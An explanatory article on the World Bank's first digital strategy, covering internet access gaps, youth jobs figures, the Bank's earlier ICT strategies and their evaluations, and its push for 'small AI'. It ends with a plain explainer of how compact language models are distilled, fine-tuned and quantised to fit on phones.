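# The World Bank's first digital strategy and its case for "small AI"

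## What the World Bank does, and who is offline

The World Bank Group launched its first digital strategy on 20 October 2026 at a summit in Seoul. The strategy aims to widen internet access in developing countries, cut the cost of phones and data, and build digital services and skills. It also covers preparing for artificial intelligence, above all for "small AI", the Bank's term for cheap tools that do a specific task and suit local conditions.

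### The institutions and their money

The World Bank Group ("the Bank") is a family of development institutions owned by 189 member governments. Four of them matter for a digital project. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends to the governments of middle-income countries, and to some poorer ones with good credit, at rates close to what it pays to borrow on the bond markets. The International Development Association (IDA) serves the poorest countries, largely with money that richer members contribute every few years. It gives them long loans at little or no interest, and grants where more debt would be dangerous. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) lends to firms, buys shares in them and advises on transactions. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures investors against political risks such as expropriation, war or a government's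 breach of contract. It also issues guarantees, which are promises to cover specified losses.

An IBRD or IDA loan might pay for a national identity system or for cable to rural schools, while IFC finances a mobile operator and MIGA insures the operator's foreign owner. In Ethiopia the Bank used several of these tools on one problem. A state-run telecom monopoly limited access and quality and kept service expensive. *IDA in Focus*, a slide deck by Patchamuthu from the Bank's digital and AI department, describes four years of joint work to open that market. IDA supported an independent regulator, the entry of competitors and the partial privatisation of the state company. IFC advised on the first full-service licences and helped to finance an entrant, Safaricom Ethiopia. MIGA provided $1 billion of guarantees, backed by $76 million from IDA to absorb the first losses.

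Patchamuthu credits the effort with 4.1 million new broadband subscriptions and a 90 per cent fall in the price of mobile data bundles. These are the Bank's own before-and-after figures, for a country of about 130 million people. Ending the monopoly would probably have lowered prices whoever paid for the groundwork. But the competitor needed a licence and a regulator before it could build anything, and a public lender can fund that kind of work when private lenders usually won't.

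The World Bank Group's insurance and guarantees have grown quickly. In the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*, a public conversation in Singapore in May 2026, the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, said the Group had underwritten $4 billion to $6 billion of such cover three years earlier and more than $20 billion in the past year. He also said 40 per cent of IFC's financing was in local currency. Local-currency financing matters for telecom projects because mobile operators earn shillings or birr. If an operator has borrowed dollars, a fall in the local currency raises its debt but not its income. Few investors can buy protection against that for the 10 to 30 years an infrastructure project lasts.

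The Bank can do little of this on its own initiative. A government has to ask for a loan and agree on the project, then repay the money unless it is poor and indebted enough to qualify for grants. IDA's borrowers also have limited allocations, so a fibre cable competes with a road or a vaccination programme for funding. IFC and MIGA need a firm that wants to invest. A Bank strategy therefore guides the Bank's staff on what to offer, and countries can decline. According to *World Bank unveils first digital strategy* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, the Bank will fit its finance, advice and guarantees to each country's priorities, and it named no separate sum for India.

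IDA has committed to supporting 50 countries with broadband access or basic digital platforms, and Patchamuthu counts 42 active digital projects in 38 countries, worth $4.98 billion. The commitment is an offer of help, which finance ministries still have to request.

### Who is offline

At the strategy's launch, the World Bank (2026) said that more than 2 billion people were offline in 2025. By its figures, 94 per cent of people in high-income countries were internet users, but only 23 per cent in low-income ones. The percentages match those in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), the yearly estimate from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline, 96 per cent of them in low- and middle-income countries.

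Two weeks after the Seoul launch, ITU (2026) published a new set of estimates.

| | ITU, November 2025 | ITU, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People offline | 2.2 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Internet use, low-income countries | 23% | 32% |
| Internet use, high-income countries | 94% | 93% |
| Women online | 71% | 74% |
| Men online | 77% | 79% |
| Urban residents online | 85% | 82% |
| Rural residents online | 58% | 63% |

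Most or all of the jump from 23 to 32 per cent in a single year is probably not real. Over the same period, internet use appears to fall by one point in high-income countries and three points in urban areas, which is hard to believe while the world total is rising. More likely, ITU had better data the second time, or some countries and districts moved between categories. ITU revises its past figures every year. It has cut its estimate of the number of people offline in 2025 from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion, and a year earlier it cut the 2024 figure from 2.6 billion to 2.3 billion. That correction of 300 million was larger than the growth in users that ITU reported for 2025, about 240 million. The gap between rich and poor countries is beyond doubt, but it would be hard to show from these figures that a programme had narrowed it by a few points.

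ITU's figure of 6.3 billion internet users, or 76 per cent, implies a total of about 8.3 billion people, which is the whole world population. The 2 billion offline therefore include infants and small children, whom phone subsidies are not meant to reach.

The offline total includes both the coverage gap, people who live where there is no broadband signal, and the usage gap, people who have a signal but do not use the internet. *Digital and AI* (2026), the World Bank's web page for this part of its work, puts 2.2 billion people offline and 228 million without broadband coverage. The difference is 1.97 billion, so about nine in ten offline people already live within reach of a network. This calculation assumes that everyone without coverage is offline, although a few may connect by satellite. Using ITU's newest offline total of 2 billion and the same coverage figure, the usage gap is a little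 under 1.8 billion.

The figure of 228 million people without coverage is plausible. ITU estimates that 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, which leaves about 250 million people out of reach. But 3G is a low standard for coverage, since it dates from around 2000. 5G networks reach 86 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones. Some people counted in the "usage" group have a signal that would make watching a video lesson or uploading a photo painfully slow.

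According to the World Bank's *digital infrastructure* page, finance alone is seldom the main barrier to closing the coverage gap. The places still without coverage have few people and low incomes, so operators see little to earn there, and weak regulation and limited competition make matters worse. The Bank attributes the far larger usage gap mainly to the cost of data and devices, and ITU's price data are consistent with this. The median mobile data package costs 1.2 per cent of average national income per person worldwide and 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries, about three times the common affordability target of 2 per cent. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, and Patchamuthu puts the number of people worldwide who cannot afford an entry-level device at 2.9 billion. In its launch announcement, the Bank also cited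 missing skills and a shortage of services worth going online for. None of these sources gives each cause's share of the usage gap, so the judgement that cost is the main cause is reasonable but not backed by a firm figure.

The Bank says on its web page that 1.4 billion of the 2.2 billion people offline are women, but ITU's data give a lower figure. In ITU's 2025 data, 29 per cent of women were offline, or about 1.2 billion of roughly 4.1 billion women and girls. The Bank's number would require about 34 per cent of women and only some 20 per cent of men to be offline, a gap more than twice as wide as the six points ITU found. The 1.4 billion would fit ITU's unrevised 2024 total of 2.6 billion people offline, so the Bank may have combined an older count of women with a newer total. ITU's 2026 percentages put the number of women offline lower still, at about 1.1 billion.

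The Ethiopia slides contain a larger discrepancy. In them, Patchamuthu puts the number of people in low- and middle-income countries who do not use the internet at "over 3 billion", next to the same 228 million without coverage. The first figure cannot be ITU's, because ITU counts fewer offline people than that in the entire world. It may be a count of people who do not use mobile internet on a phone of their own, which would treat anyone who borrows a relative's handset as offline. On either count the usage gap is many times the coverage gap, which is the strongest reason for a digital strategy to deal with prices and skills as well as cables.

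### The jobs figures

The Bank bases its case for the strategy on employment as much as on access. It expects 1.2 billion young people to reach working age in developing countries within 10 to 15 years, and those countries' economies to create about 420 million jobs in that time, a difference of 780 million. Banga has built much of the Bank's message around the first two numbers, although one is far more reliable than the other.

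The 1.2 billion figure is reliable. *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and Stamm, 2026) took it from United Nations population projections. It is the number of people in developing economies who will be between 15 and 24 years old in 2035. They are all already alive, the youngest at about six, so only very large changes in mortality or migration could change the figure much. Just over 330 million will live in Sub-Saharan Africa and about 280 million each in South Asia and in East Asia and the Pacific. The same age group numbered about 960 million in 2000.

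The period given for the 1.2 billion figure has varied. Banga said ten years at the Lowy Institute in Sydney in September 2024, as Timeturk's *World Bank chief says 1.2B young people to look for jobs* reported, and that is how long a group aged 15 to 24 takes to come of age. By the launch the period had become 10 to 15 years, and in Singapore Banga said 15. At 120 million people a year, about 1.8 billion young people would reach working age in 15 years. Extending the period without raising the number makes the pressure look milder than the projections imply.

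The 420 million figure is much less certain, and it may not mean what the announcement suggests. In Sydney, Banga said that the job market would "only offer spots for 420 million of them". A commentary from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, gives the likely calculation, which comes from a new World Bank report. Of the 1.2 billion, just over 400 million would have a job in 2035, about 500 million would still be in education or training, and about 300 million would be in neither. The two figures match closely. If this is the source of the 420 million, it counts how many people in one age group will be working in 2035, not how many jobs developing economies will create.

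Most of the 780 million people in the gap would be students and trainees, many of them only just of working age, and young people staying in school is not a failure of the labour market. The group to worry about is the 300 million who are neither working nor learning, still a very large number and a quarter of the total. The Center for Global Development notes that the report presents even this split as an extrapolation that depends on its assumptions.

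Banga, the Bank's president, also took the economists' figure "with a grain of salt" in the Singapore conversation. He supposed that they might be wrong by half and that 600 million jobs would appear. By the Bank's way of counting, that would still leave 600 million people without jobs.

In 2015 a committee of British MPs warned, in the UK Parliament's *Youth unemployment in developing countries a ticking timebomb threatening unrest*, that 600 million young people would enter the job market within a decade and find 200 million jobs. That is one job for every three young people, almost exactly the ratio in the Bank's current figures. Because the ratio has barely changed while the numbers have doubled, it looks less like a sign of a worsening shortage than a result of many people in this age group still being students. IPS's *For Development, Jobs May Outweigh Growth, World Bank Says* (2012)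 reported an older Bank estimate that the world would need 600 million new jobs over 15 years just to keep employment rates steady. This estimate is more useful because it accounts for older people leaving work as well as young people entering it.

Any such count also depends on how a job is defined. Banga includes small farming and self-employment. By that definition, few adults in a poor country are without a job, because few can afford not to work. Martin Rama, a Bank economist, told IPS in 2012 that most of the poor work long hours but do not earn enough to get by. These people lack productive work, and a tool that raises a farmer's yield could help them without increasing the number of jobs.

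Economists disagree about whether jobs are the right target. The Center for Global Development commentary argues that many would aim for productive growth and expect employment to follow. Past growth gives some reason to doubt that it follows automatically. In *Opening Remarks Presentation Indermit Gill ABCDE 2026*, slides by a senior Bank economist, Gill (2026) notes that employment has grown much more slowly than output, with the widest gaps in East and South Asia.

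The Bank expects digital technology to support jobs in five priority sectors: infrastructure and energy, agribusiness, health care, tourism and higher-value manufacturing. Gill's slides preview a Bank report that finds poor people mostly work outside those sectors. Yet farming employs almost half of all workers in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Chrimes and colleagues. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if much of that farming is done on small plots to feed the family and the Bank does not count it as agribusiness.

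## The Bank's digital work before the strategy, up to 2025

The Bank calls the strategy it launched in Seoul its first digital strategy. It is the first with that name, but the Bank had already published strategies for information and communication technology (ICT), an older name for much the same work, in 2002 and 2012. Both covered networks, skills and the use of technology in public services. The Bank's own evaluators later assessed the results of the 2002 strategy.

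### Two strategies under an older name

Through the 1990s the Bank's work in this field was mostly telecom reform of the kind it later supported in Ethiopia. In the World Bank's *Information and Communication Technologies* (2002), staff judged that this had gone well but was no longer enough, because the gap between countries in more advanced services was still growing. They set four directions:

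- extend reform from telephones to the internet, broadcasting and the post
- draw private money into networks, and support access where companies would not build on their own
- train people in ICT skills
- put more technology into projects for health, education and government

The last two directions got less attention than the list suggests. The World Bank described the document as mainly a business strategy for infrastructure. It thought a single detailed plan for using ICT in every sector would be a "Sisyphean" task, and left the matter to the sector departments.

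Ten years later the Bank took on more of that task. Its plan to 2015, *ICT for Greater Development Impact* (2012), had three parts. "Transform" meant using technology to make governments more open and improve their services. "Innovate" covered skills, start-ups and local IT industries. "Connect" focused on affordable broadband, since mobile telephony had by then spread largely through private investment. At the launch, the World Bank (2012) cited the growth of mobile phones, cheaper devices and social media as reasons for a new plan.

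Much of this would fit in the 2026 strategy. In slides from May, Choi (2026), a Bank economist, describes the new mission as connecting people, governments and firms to digital services, using digital tools and AI safely, and creating jobs. Only AI has no counterpart in the Bank's 2012 writing, which already covered broadband for women, training for ICT jobs and cheaper mobile devices.

The Bank seems to have gone about ten years without a strategy of this kind, which gives some support to calling the new one its "first". *Universal Digital Inclusion and Usage* (2022), a planning paper by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, includes a short history of such documents. After 2012, it lists only two papers on disruptive technologies, from 2018 and 2019. But it also calls the 2002 document the Bank's first ICT strategy.

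### What the evaluators found in 2011

The Independent Evaluation Group is part of the Bank but reports to its board, not its management. The group's fullest study of the Bank's digital work is *Capturing Technology for Development*, published in 2011, which covers the financial years 2003 to 2010. The evaluators read project files, interviewed staff and outsiders, surveyed project leaders and reviewed a sample of 20 countries. Most of the relevant loans (84 per cent) paid for several things, so a loan's overall rating showed little about its telecom part, and the evaluators had to rate that part separately.

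| Type of work | Share that met its objectives |
|---|---|
| World Bank loans for telecom reform | 60% |
| World Bank projects aimed directly at access for poor or remote people | 30% |
| ICT components in other World Bank projects | nearly 60% |
| IFC investments in telecom companies | about 75% |
| IFC investments in IT companies | about 25% |

Reform loans succeeded twice as often as projects meant to bring service directly to people the market had missed. Among reform loans, those that supported a government's budget in return for policy changes had a higher success rate (71 per cent) than those for specific investments (50 per cent). The evaluators cited Armenia as an example of success. With Bank support, it passed a telecom law in 2005 and licensed more operators, and mobile subscriptions rose from 10 per 100 people to 85 by 2009.

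The evaluators also compared countries statistically and found that mobile phones spread faster where the Bank or IFC had supported the sector, even after allowing for income and country risk. The support may not explain the difference, however, because the evaluators also found that reform worked where governments were committed to it, and commitment is hard to measure and control for. A government that asked the Bank for help in opening its market may have been about to open it anyway.

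The 30 per cent figure rests on few cases. The evaluators counted 24 investment projects aimed at underserved areas. Of these, 11 had failed or ended in cancellation, two had fully met their objectives and four were still at an early stage. In Guatemala the Bank approved $15.7 million in 2006 to subsidise rural services. The loan took 18 months to come into force, and an amendment took another 12. Meanwhile the number of mobile subscriptions in the country rose from 8 million to 18 million, and the government cancelled the scheme as unnecessary. (Those are national totals, and they can't show how many of the new subscribers lived in the villages that the scheme was for.)

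Several projects relied on universal service funds, which collect a small charge from phone customers or operators and use it to subsidise service in places where operators would otherwise lose money. Governments often collected the charge but failed to spend it. Brazil had built up about $4 billion in its fund that it had not used for the intended purpose. Pakistan and Chile were among the few good examples of targeted subsidies. Pakistan gave its fund to a non-profit with professional managers, who committed over 60 per cent of the money in four years. In Chile, a Bank study helped the government redesign its fund and the bidding for subsidies, and the evaluators expected broadband to reach more than 90 per cent of rural people by early 2012.

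Management accepted all the recommendations but objected to the verdict on subsidies, replying that many projects had ended because the market moved faster than almost anyone had foreseen. In its view, this made the subsidies obsolete but did not prove the Bank ineffective. The evaluators' count partly supports this, since in seven projects the Bank's money was no longer needed because companies had extended their networks or governments had built up funds of their own. LIRNEasia's *how evaluations get reported* (2012), a comment from an Asian think tank on telecom policy, similarly suggests that successful general reform contributed to the failure of some targeted efforts. It also disputes a claim that 80 per cent of the Bank's work had failed.

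Management was largely right about telephones, but its defence may not apply to people who still have no signal. Mobile operators in the 2000s were expanding into places where they could make money. Operators have already considered and rejected most of the areas without a signal today, so a company is less likely to get there before a slow subsidy scheme does. The evaluators' complaints about delay and weak administration matter more in these areas, because the market will not make up for either problem.

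Technology components within other projects also ran into trouble. About 1,300 investment projects, 74 per cent of those the Bank approved in the period, included some ICT, such as a tax system or computers for schools. In projects to improve public administration, governments changed, cancelled or substantially delayed more than 70 per cent of the ICT components. Buying the equipment and services under the Bank's rules took 27 months on average, a long time for computers given how quickly they become outdated. Management fairly pointed out that private and public ICT projects elsewhere succeed only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Any plan that relies on such projects should therefore allow for many of them falling short.

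The Bank Group had put $4.2 billion into the ICT sector over the period, about 1 per cent of what private companies invested in telecoms in developing countries. Because the Bank was such a small investor, an outside panel that reviewed the study took a more radical view. It thought the Bank should sometimes "declare victory" and move its money to where companies would not invest. The panel included a former president of Costa Rica and the former head of the Kenyan operator Safaricom.

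### Whether the finding held

Later reviews have not settled whether poor or remote customers got a service they could afford. The figures in the Independent Evaluation Group's follow-up on its advice about access measure activity. The group recorded 21 projects that built networks jointly with private companies, against a target of 22 by 2016. Lending for such networks had grown from $736 million to $1.1 billion.

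A second evaluation, *Mobilizing Technology for Development* (2021), assessed how ready the Bank was to help countries with new technologies. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's summary, the Bank was best prepared in its traditional strengths, such as giving advice, acting as a neutral broker between governments and companies, and attracting money for infrastructure. It was less prepared to help countries teach new skills, to hire staff who knew the technology, or to reward staff for taking risks. Skills had also been a weak area in 2011, when the evaluators found that the Bank had completed only two projects to teach them.

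The 2022 planning paper was for a third evaluation, due in May 2023, which was to cover access again, along with cost and skills. The paper reports that between the financial years 2011 and 2021 the Bank approved 143 loans and grants for digital inclusion, worth $13 billion, and that only 20 of them had affordability among their objectives. The evaluators also checked 25 projects for lessons and found evidence on the supply of networks in 24, on affordability in 14, and on skills or useful content in 10. The sample was not random, but it suggests that the Bank has learned most about building networks and least about why people with a signal stay offline, even though they make up about nine in ten of all offline people.

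The Bank's own results reports don't fill this gap. The World Bank (2023) reported that broadband access in Africa rose from 26 to 36 per cent of the population between 2019 and 2022, and that the price of a gigabyte of mobile data fell from 10.5 to 5 per cent of average monthly income. It presented these figures alongside its support for telecom regulators and for rural networks in Niger and Malawi. But access in North Africa rose from 27 to 55 per cent, which by itself would explain roughly half of the continent's rise, and a continental average can't isolate the Bank's contribution.

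A newer project in Niger looks more like the targeted schemes that struggled in the 2000s. According to Patchamuthu, IDA money helped pay for mobile sites and 123 village centres where people can make digital transactions and learn basic skills. He credits the effort with 8.4 million new mobile money accounts and with enabling 151,000 people to make or receive payments. The 8.4 million may include customers of a MIGA-insured mobile money company, who would have had little to do with the village centres, so the 151,000 is probably the better measure of what the project itself did.

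The Bank's 2016 World Development Report, *Digital Dividends*, offered a general explanation for such results. It argued that digital technology brings broad benefits only when a country also has competition among firms, workers with the right skills and institutions that answer to the public. Technology had raised growth and improved services in many places, but its overall effect had fallen short and its benefits were uneven, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's summary of the report. The report still called for closing the gap in internet access.

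The 2011 results fit this argument fairly well. The Bank did best where it promoted competition. Its computer systems for governments tended to fail when officials bought them without changing how their offices worked. A lender can finance cables more easily than accountability, because a contractor can deliver a cable more or less on time but can't deliver a trustworthy tax office in the same way.

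### The build-up under Banga

The Bank has moved its digital staff between departments several times. Patchamuthu's timeline begins in 1995 with a unit that combined telecoms with energy and mining. From 2000 the World Bank and IFC ran a joint ICT department, which they dissolved in 2010 as part of a wider reorganisation at IFC. The evaluators warned at the time that the split would make it harder for the two institutions to coordinate. In 2014 the Bank combined ICT with transport, and in 2018 it gave digital development its own department. From late 2022, according to the World Bank, that department worked in five areas: broadband, data infrastructure, the ICT industry and its jobs, digital safeguards, and the use of digital technology for climate goals.

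Banga, a former head of Mastercard, gave digital work a higher rank within the Bank. In March 2024 the Bank held its first Global Digital Summit in Washington, where the speakers included the heads of Microsoft and Verizon. Edwards (2024), in *World Bank embraces digital transformation*, reported that Banga was creating a new vice presidency for digital work, which put it on a level with the Bank's other main subjects. The new department, which the Bank calls a "vertical", started in July 2024 with Sangbu Kim as its vice president. The department's work extends well beyond its own loans. Patchamuthu counts 206 other IDA projects with digital components, in 65 countries. In 2011, lack of expert support was one of the main complaints about such components.

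At the summit Banga also faced the objection that the Bank should bring electricity to the more than 600 million people in Africa who lack it before working on internet access. "There is no tradeoff," he answered. Those people need power, but by his count another billion and a half have electricity and are still offline, and others are online but get little use from it. He said the Bank could work for all three groups at once.

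This is convincing as an answer about people. Mobile coverage has also spread further than electricity. The Independent Evaluation Group's 2022 paper put mobile coverage at 97 per cent of the world's population and electricity at 87 per cent, though people within range of a mast may not own a phone or be able to charge it. The answer is weaker on money, because fibre and power lines compete for the same limited IDA allocation. They compete less where one project can provide both, which the Bank is exploring in rural Madagascar with combined digital and off-grid energy services.

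Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development told Edwards in an interview that he was glad the Bank was starting to treat digital systems as shared infrastructure, like roads, that many services can use. But he wanted it to monitor systematically whether its projects made services easier and cheaper for people. He had good reason to ask, because in 2011 the evaluators found that 52 per cent of the Bank's policy loans for telecom reform had no indicator for telecom results.

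The Bank held a second summit in March 2025. In the World Bank's *Evolving to create digital pathways for all*, Kim described a new programme, Accelerating Digitalization, that brings the Bank's digital efforts together in three ways. Neighbouring countries would share networks and align their rules so that companies could operate in a single, larger market. Governments would build digital public infrastructure, the common systems for identity, payments and data exchange. And the World Bank, IFC and MIGA would combine their loans, investments and guarantees, the kind of coordination the evaluators had feared losing when the joint department closed.

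At the same summit, the Bank started a programme, with money from the Gates Foundation, to provide women with affordable connections and digital skills. According to Kim, the programme also covers smartphones and cheaper data. The World Bank (2025) linked the programme to a broader goal of connecting 300 million more women to broadband by 2030.

The difficulty of that goal depends on which women the Bank counts. If women were half of the roughly 240 million new users that ITU reported for 2025, 300 million women would come online in two and a half years at that pace, without any new effort from the Bank. The goal is far harder if the Bank counts only women connected by its own projects, and someone would have to check, project by project, that those women would not have come online anyway.

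## "Small AI": where the term came from and how the tools are built

By October 2025 the Bank's leaders were also talking about "small AI". In a speech to the annual meetings on 17 October, Banga mentioned "digital tools like small AI" as part of a plan to help small farmers earn more, but did not define the term (*Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga*, 2025). At the same meetings Axel van Trotsenburg, the Bank's senior managing director, recommended small AI for farmers and small businesses, according to GZERO Media's *Axel van Trotsenburg reflects on his 37-year career at the World Bank* (2025).

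Twelve days later, Anna Bjerde, the World Bank's Managing Director of Operations, gave a fuller account in a keynote address to business leaders in South Korea (Bjerde, 2025). She described two kinds of AI. "Big AI" needs a lot of computing power, reliable electricity, large amounts of data and people who know how to use it, and few developing countries have all four. Small AI "uses localized models and smaller computer systems". Her examples of small AI were a farmer identifying a crop disease and a doctor diagnosing patients across remote clinics.

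The Bank may not have coined the term. Software companies already used "small language model" for a compact model that handles text. *How to Make AI More Useful* (Chakravorti, 2025), published in *Foreign Policy* on 27 October, contrasted Small AI with Big AI and predicted that Big AI was heading for a crash. The Bank later cited that article for the term, along with a January 2026 blog post from United Nations University, *Small AI, Big Results*. Banga's speech is older than both, so the phrase was probably circulating among development specialists that autumn without a single author.

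In November 2025 "small AI" reached one of the Bank's regular publications, the *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, subtitled *Strengthening AI Foundations*. Most of the report is about what countries lack, with a chapter on each of the "four Cs" (connectivity, compute, context and competency). Van Trotsenburg wrote in the foreword that the spread of small AI in poorer countries was a "promising trend", but that they would need to keep investing in the foundations to use AI at scale. He also referred to "our new World Bank Group digital strategy", with AI readiness as a core part, eleven months before the strategy's launch in Seoul.

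The foreword cites growth in job advertisements mentioning AI as evidence of momentum. These were growing by 16 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 11 per cent in lower-middle-income ones, against 2 per cent in high-income countries. But the poorer countries started from much less. In the first half of 2025, the share of online job advertisements asking for AI skills was still more than five times higher in high-income than in middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

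### The gap in use

By July 2026, when Sangbu Kim and Jonathan Nagao of the World Bank's digital and AI department wrote *Small AI, big bets*, the argument for small AI had become a business argument. They start from a gap in the use of generative AI, which produces text, speech or images. By early 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries were using it, compared with under 1 per cent in low-income countries.

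Both figures leave out people who are offline, so the gap across whole populations is wider. ITU estimates that 94 per cent of people in rich countries and 23 per cent in the poorest used the internet in 2025. On those estimates, roughly 23 per cent of all people in rich countries were using generative AI, compared with fewer than one in 400 in the poorest. That is a ratio of about 100 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 among internet users.

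Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, supplied more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank factsheet *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Low-income countries supplied less than 1 per cent. An argument that starts from the poorest countries therefore doesn't carry over directly to India, which Bank officials use for many of their examples. The figures for early 2025 were also more than a year old when Kim and Nagao used them, a long time for a technology spreading this fast.

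Kim and Nagao say the gap is more than a connectivity problem, because most AI tools assume reliable power, fast internet and large private datasets. Their figures partly support this, since lack of a connection can't directly explain low use among people already online, although a slow or expensive connection might. They propose helping local start-ups grow. One of their examples is a Nigerian company whose tool turns doctors' speech into structured clinical notes, offline, on a small computer in the hospital ward.

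### Two designs under one name

Kim and Nagao define small AI as AI that suits one task, uses little energy, copes with intermittent internet and works in local languages. The definition does not limit the size of the model. Other Bank descriptions put more weight on the device. The World Bank's April brief, *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), refers to "practical, affordable solutions that run on everyday devices".

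Just before the Seoul launch, Paschal Donohoe, the Bank's chief knowledge officer, gave another description of small AI in a Guardian interview, which Graphic Online reprinted as *World Bank says ‘small AI’ could transform developing countries*. He said it would work locally, "with low connectivity" and in the community's own language, and "tends to be available on your mobile phone". In the World Development Report, Bank economists describe small AI more broadly. They say a small model can run offline on a phone or laptop, but "the model can also remain large in the cloud", where a user reaches it from a basic phone by text message or voice call.

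Donohoe makes the local language part of the definition and has a mobile phone in mind. The economists start from what is scarce, such as power, connections and devices, and accept any design that works around the shortage. "Available on your phone" could mean that the model runs on the phone or that the phone connects to a model elsewhere, and journalists have tended to assume the first. Stan (2026), in *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries*, described "compact models that run on a mobile phone with a weak signal". But a model that runs on the phone needs no signal once installed, so a tool that needs even a weak one is probably sending data to a computer elsewhere.

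The Bank's examples have mixed the two designs since early on. In the World Bank's earlier post *Small AI, big impact*, Kim and a colleague, Christine Zhenwei Qiang, wrote that small AI runs on ordinary smartphones or laptops. Their examples included weather forecasts by text message in Ghana and Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils reach through WhatsApp. Bank officials also often mention farmers photographing their crops, and this example comes in two versions. Nuru, an app used in Kenya, produces the diagnosis on the phone itself. In Banga's version, reported in Daily Excelsior's *World Bank chief backs ‘Small AI’ for farmers, rural communities* (2026), a farmer in Uttar Pradesh sends the photograph from an old phone and gets advice from agricultural experts in the region.

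| Tool | What the user does | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Photographs a diseased leaf | On the phone, offline |
| Cough Against TB | Records a cough | On the phone, offline |
| Nigerian clinical notes tool | Speaks during a consultation | On a small computer in the ward, offline |
| PROMPTS | Texts a question about pregnancy or a baby in Swahili | On the service's own server |
| Rori | Answers mathematics questions by text | Remotely, on a large model |
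| Ask Viamo Anything | Dials a local number and asks aloud | Remotely, on a large model |

The two tools in the middle of the table show an option between running a model on a phone and running it in a distant data centre. A clinic or charity can run a medium-sized model on its own machine and let cheap phones connect to it.

Which of the advertised benefits a user gets depends on where the model runs. The World Bank lists lower cost, energy use and connectivity needs as advantages of small AI over large AI. An organisation that runs an open model on its own hardware also pays no fee per use and can keep its data in the country. Rori and Ask Viamo Anything use large remote models, so they have the reach of small AI but not its energy savings or its independence from a foreign supplier. The difference also matters politically. At Davos in 2026, Banga told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that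 a conversation fixed on large Western systems would "lose hearts and minds" in emerging markets. A phone line to one of those systems may be very useful to a farmer, but it leaves the country just as dependent on them.

The remote design has the large advantage of working on the phones people have. Far more adults in low-income countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and a basic handset can't run a language model of any useful size. CGIAR, a global network of farm research centres, says that smartphone apps for farming are often expensive, and that smallholders may not get through to call centres or get much help from them.

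### Making a compact model

Few small teams train a language model from scratch. They usually choose an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count largely determines how much memory it needs. Besides size, the team has to check whether the licence allows the intended use and how much text in the local language the model was trained on. The training text matters because later steps can improve a model's existing Swahili, for example, much more easily than they can teach it the language.

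The next step, distillation, trains a small model to copy a larger one. After the words "Spray the leaves early in the", the larger model might give "morning" a probability of 80 per cent, "day" 12 per cent and "season" 5 per cent. The developer adjusts the small model until its probabilities come close to these. Each example teaches the small model more than ordinary text would, because ordinary text shows only the one word that came next. In a simpler version, the larger model writes thousands of answers and the small one trains on those.

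The companies that publish open models often do this work themselves. Meta made the one-billion and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 partly through distillation in 2024, so a start-up in Nairobi can download a model that has already been distilled. The smaller model inherits the larger one's mistakes, including its weaknesses in local languages. Making a good general model is still expensive, even at this size. The World Bank notes that it takes a lot of computing power and expertise, whether a developer starts from scratch or compresses a larger model, and that a model meant for many tasks needs broad safety testing.

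Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or language, such as real questions from mothers with answers that nurses have approved. Updating all the parameters would need expensive hardware, so developers often use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation. A typical block of a three-billion-parameter model is a grid of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, or about 9.4 million. Low-rank adaptation leaves that grid unchanged and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin grids of 3,072 by 8 and 8 by 3,072. The thin grids hold about 49,000 numbers in total, half of one per cent of the original, so a small team can afford the work.

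PROMPTS, the Kenyan service for new and expectant mothers, relies on a Swahili model adapted from Meta's Llama. A fine-tuned model can beat a much bigger one at a narrow job. The World Development Report cites a small model that did better at flagging hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. Fine-tuning is less suitable for facts that change, such as this week's rainfall forecast or the price of fertiliser, so a tool has to look those up.

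### What fits on a phone

The last step, quantisation, stores each parameter with fewer bits. Developers commonly distribute models at 16 bits per parameter, which allows 65,536 different values, while four bits allow only 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.23 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.03. One error hardly matters, but quantising a model introduces billions of them, which together reduce its accuracy somewhat. To limit this loss, developers divide the parameters into small groups and give each group its own scale, so that a group of tiny numbers gets tiny steps.

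The memory a model needs is its number of parameters times the bits for each, divided by eight to get bytes. For three billion parameters:

- at 16 bits, 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 GB
- at 4 bits, 3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 GB

Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 1.7 GB. The phone also needs working memory for the conversation. A typical model of this size uses about 0.11 MB for each token, the word or piece of a word that language models process one at a time, so 4,000 tokens of questions, documents and answers take up nearly 0.5 GB. The model and the conversation together need about 2.2 GB.

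An entry-level Android phone usually has 2 to 4 GB of memory, and the operating system and open apps use much of it. A three-billion-parameter model therefore can't run on a 2 GB phone and barely fits on a 4 GB one. A one-billion-parameter model, which needs about 0.6 GB plus working memory, is more realistic but less capable. People who buy mobile data in small bundles also have to pay for the larger model's 1.7 GB download, and may have to pay again for each new version.

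Speed is another limit. To produce each token, the phone normally must read all the parameters, so a handset that can move 10 GB a second would manage about six tokens a second at best. English needs a little more than one token per word. Many African languages need more, because developers chose the tokens mainly to suit English and other common languages. At three tokens per word, the phone would produce only about two words a second.

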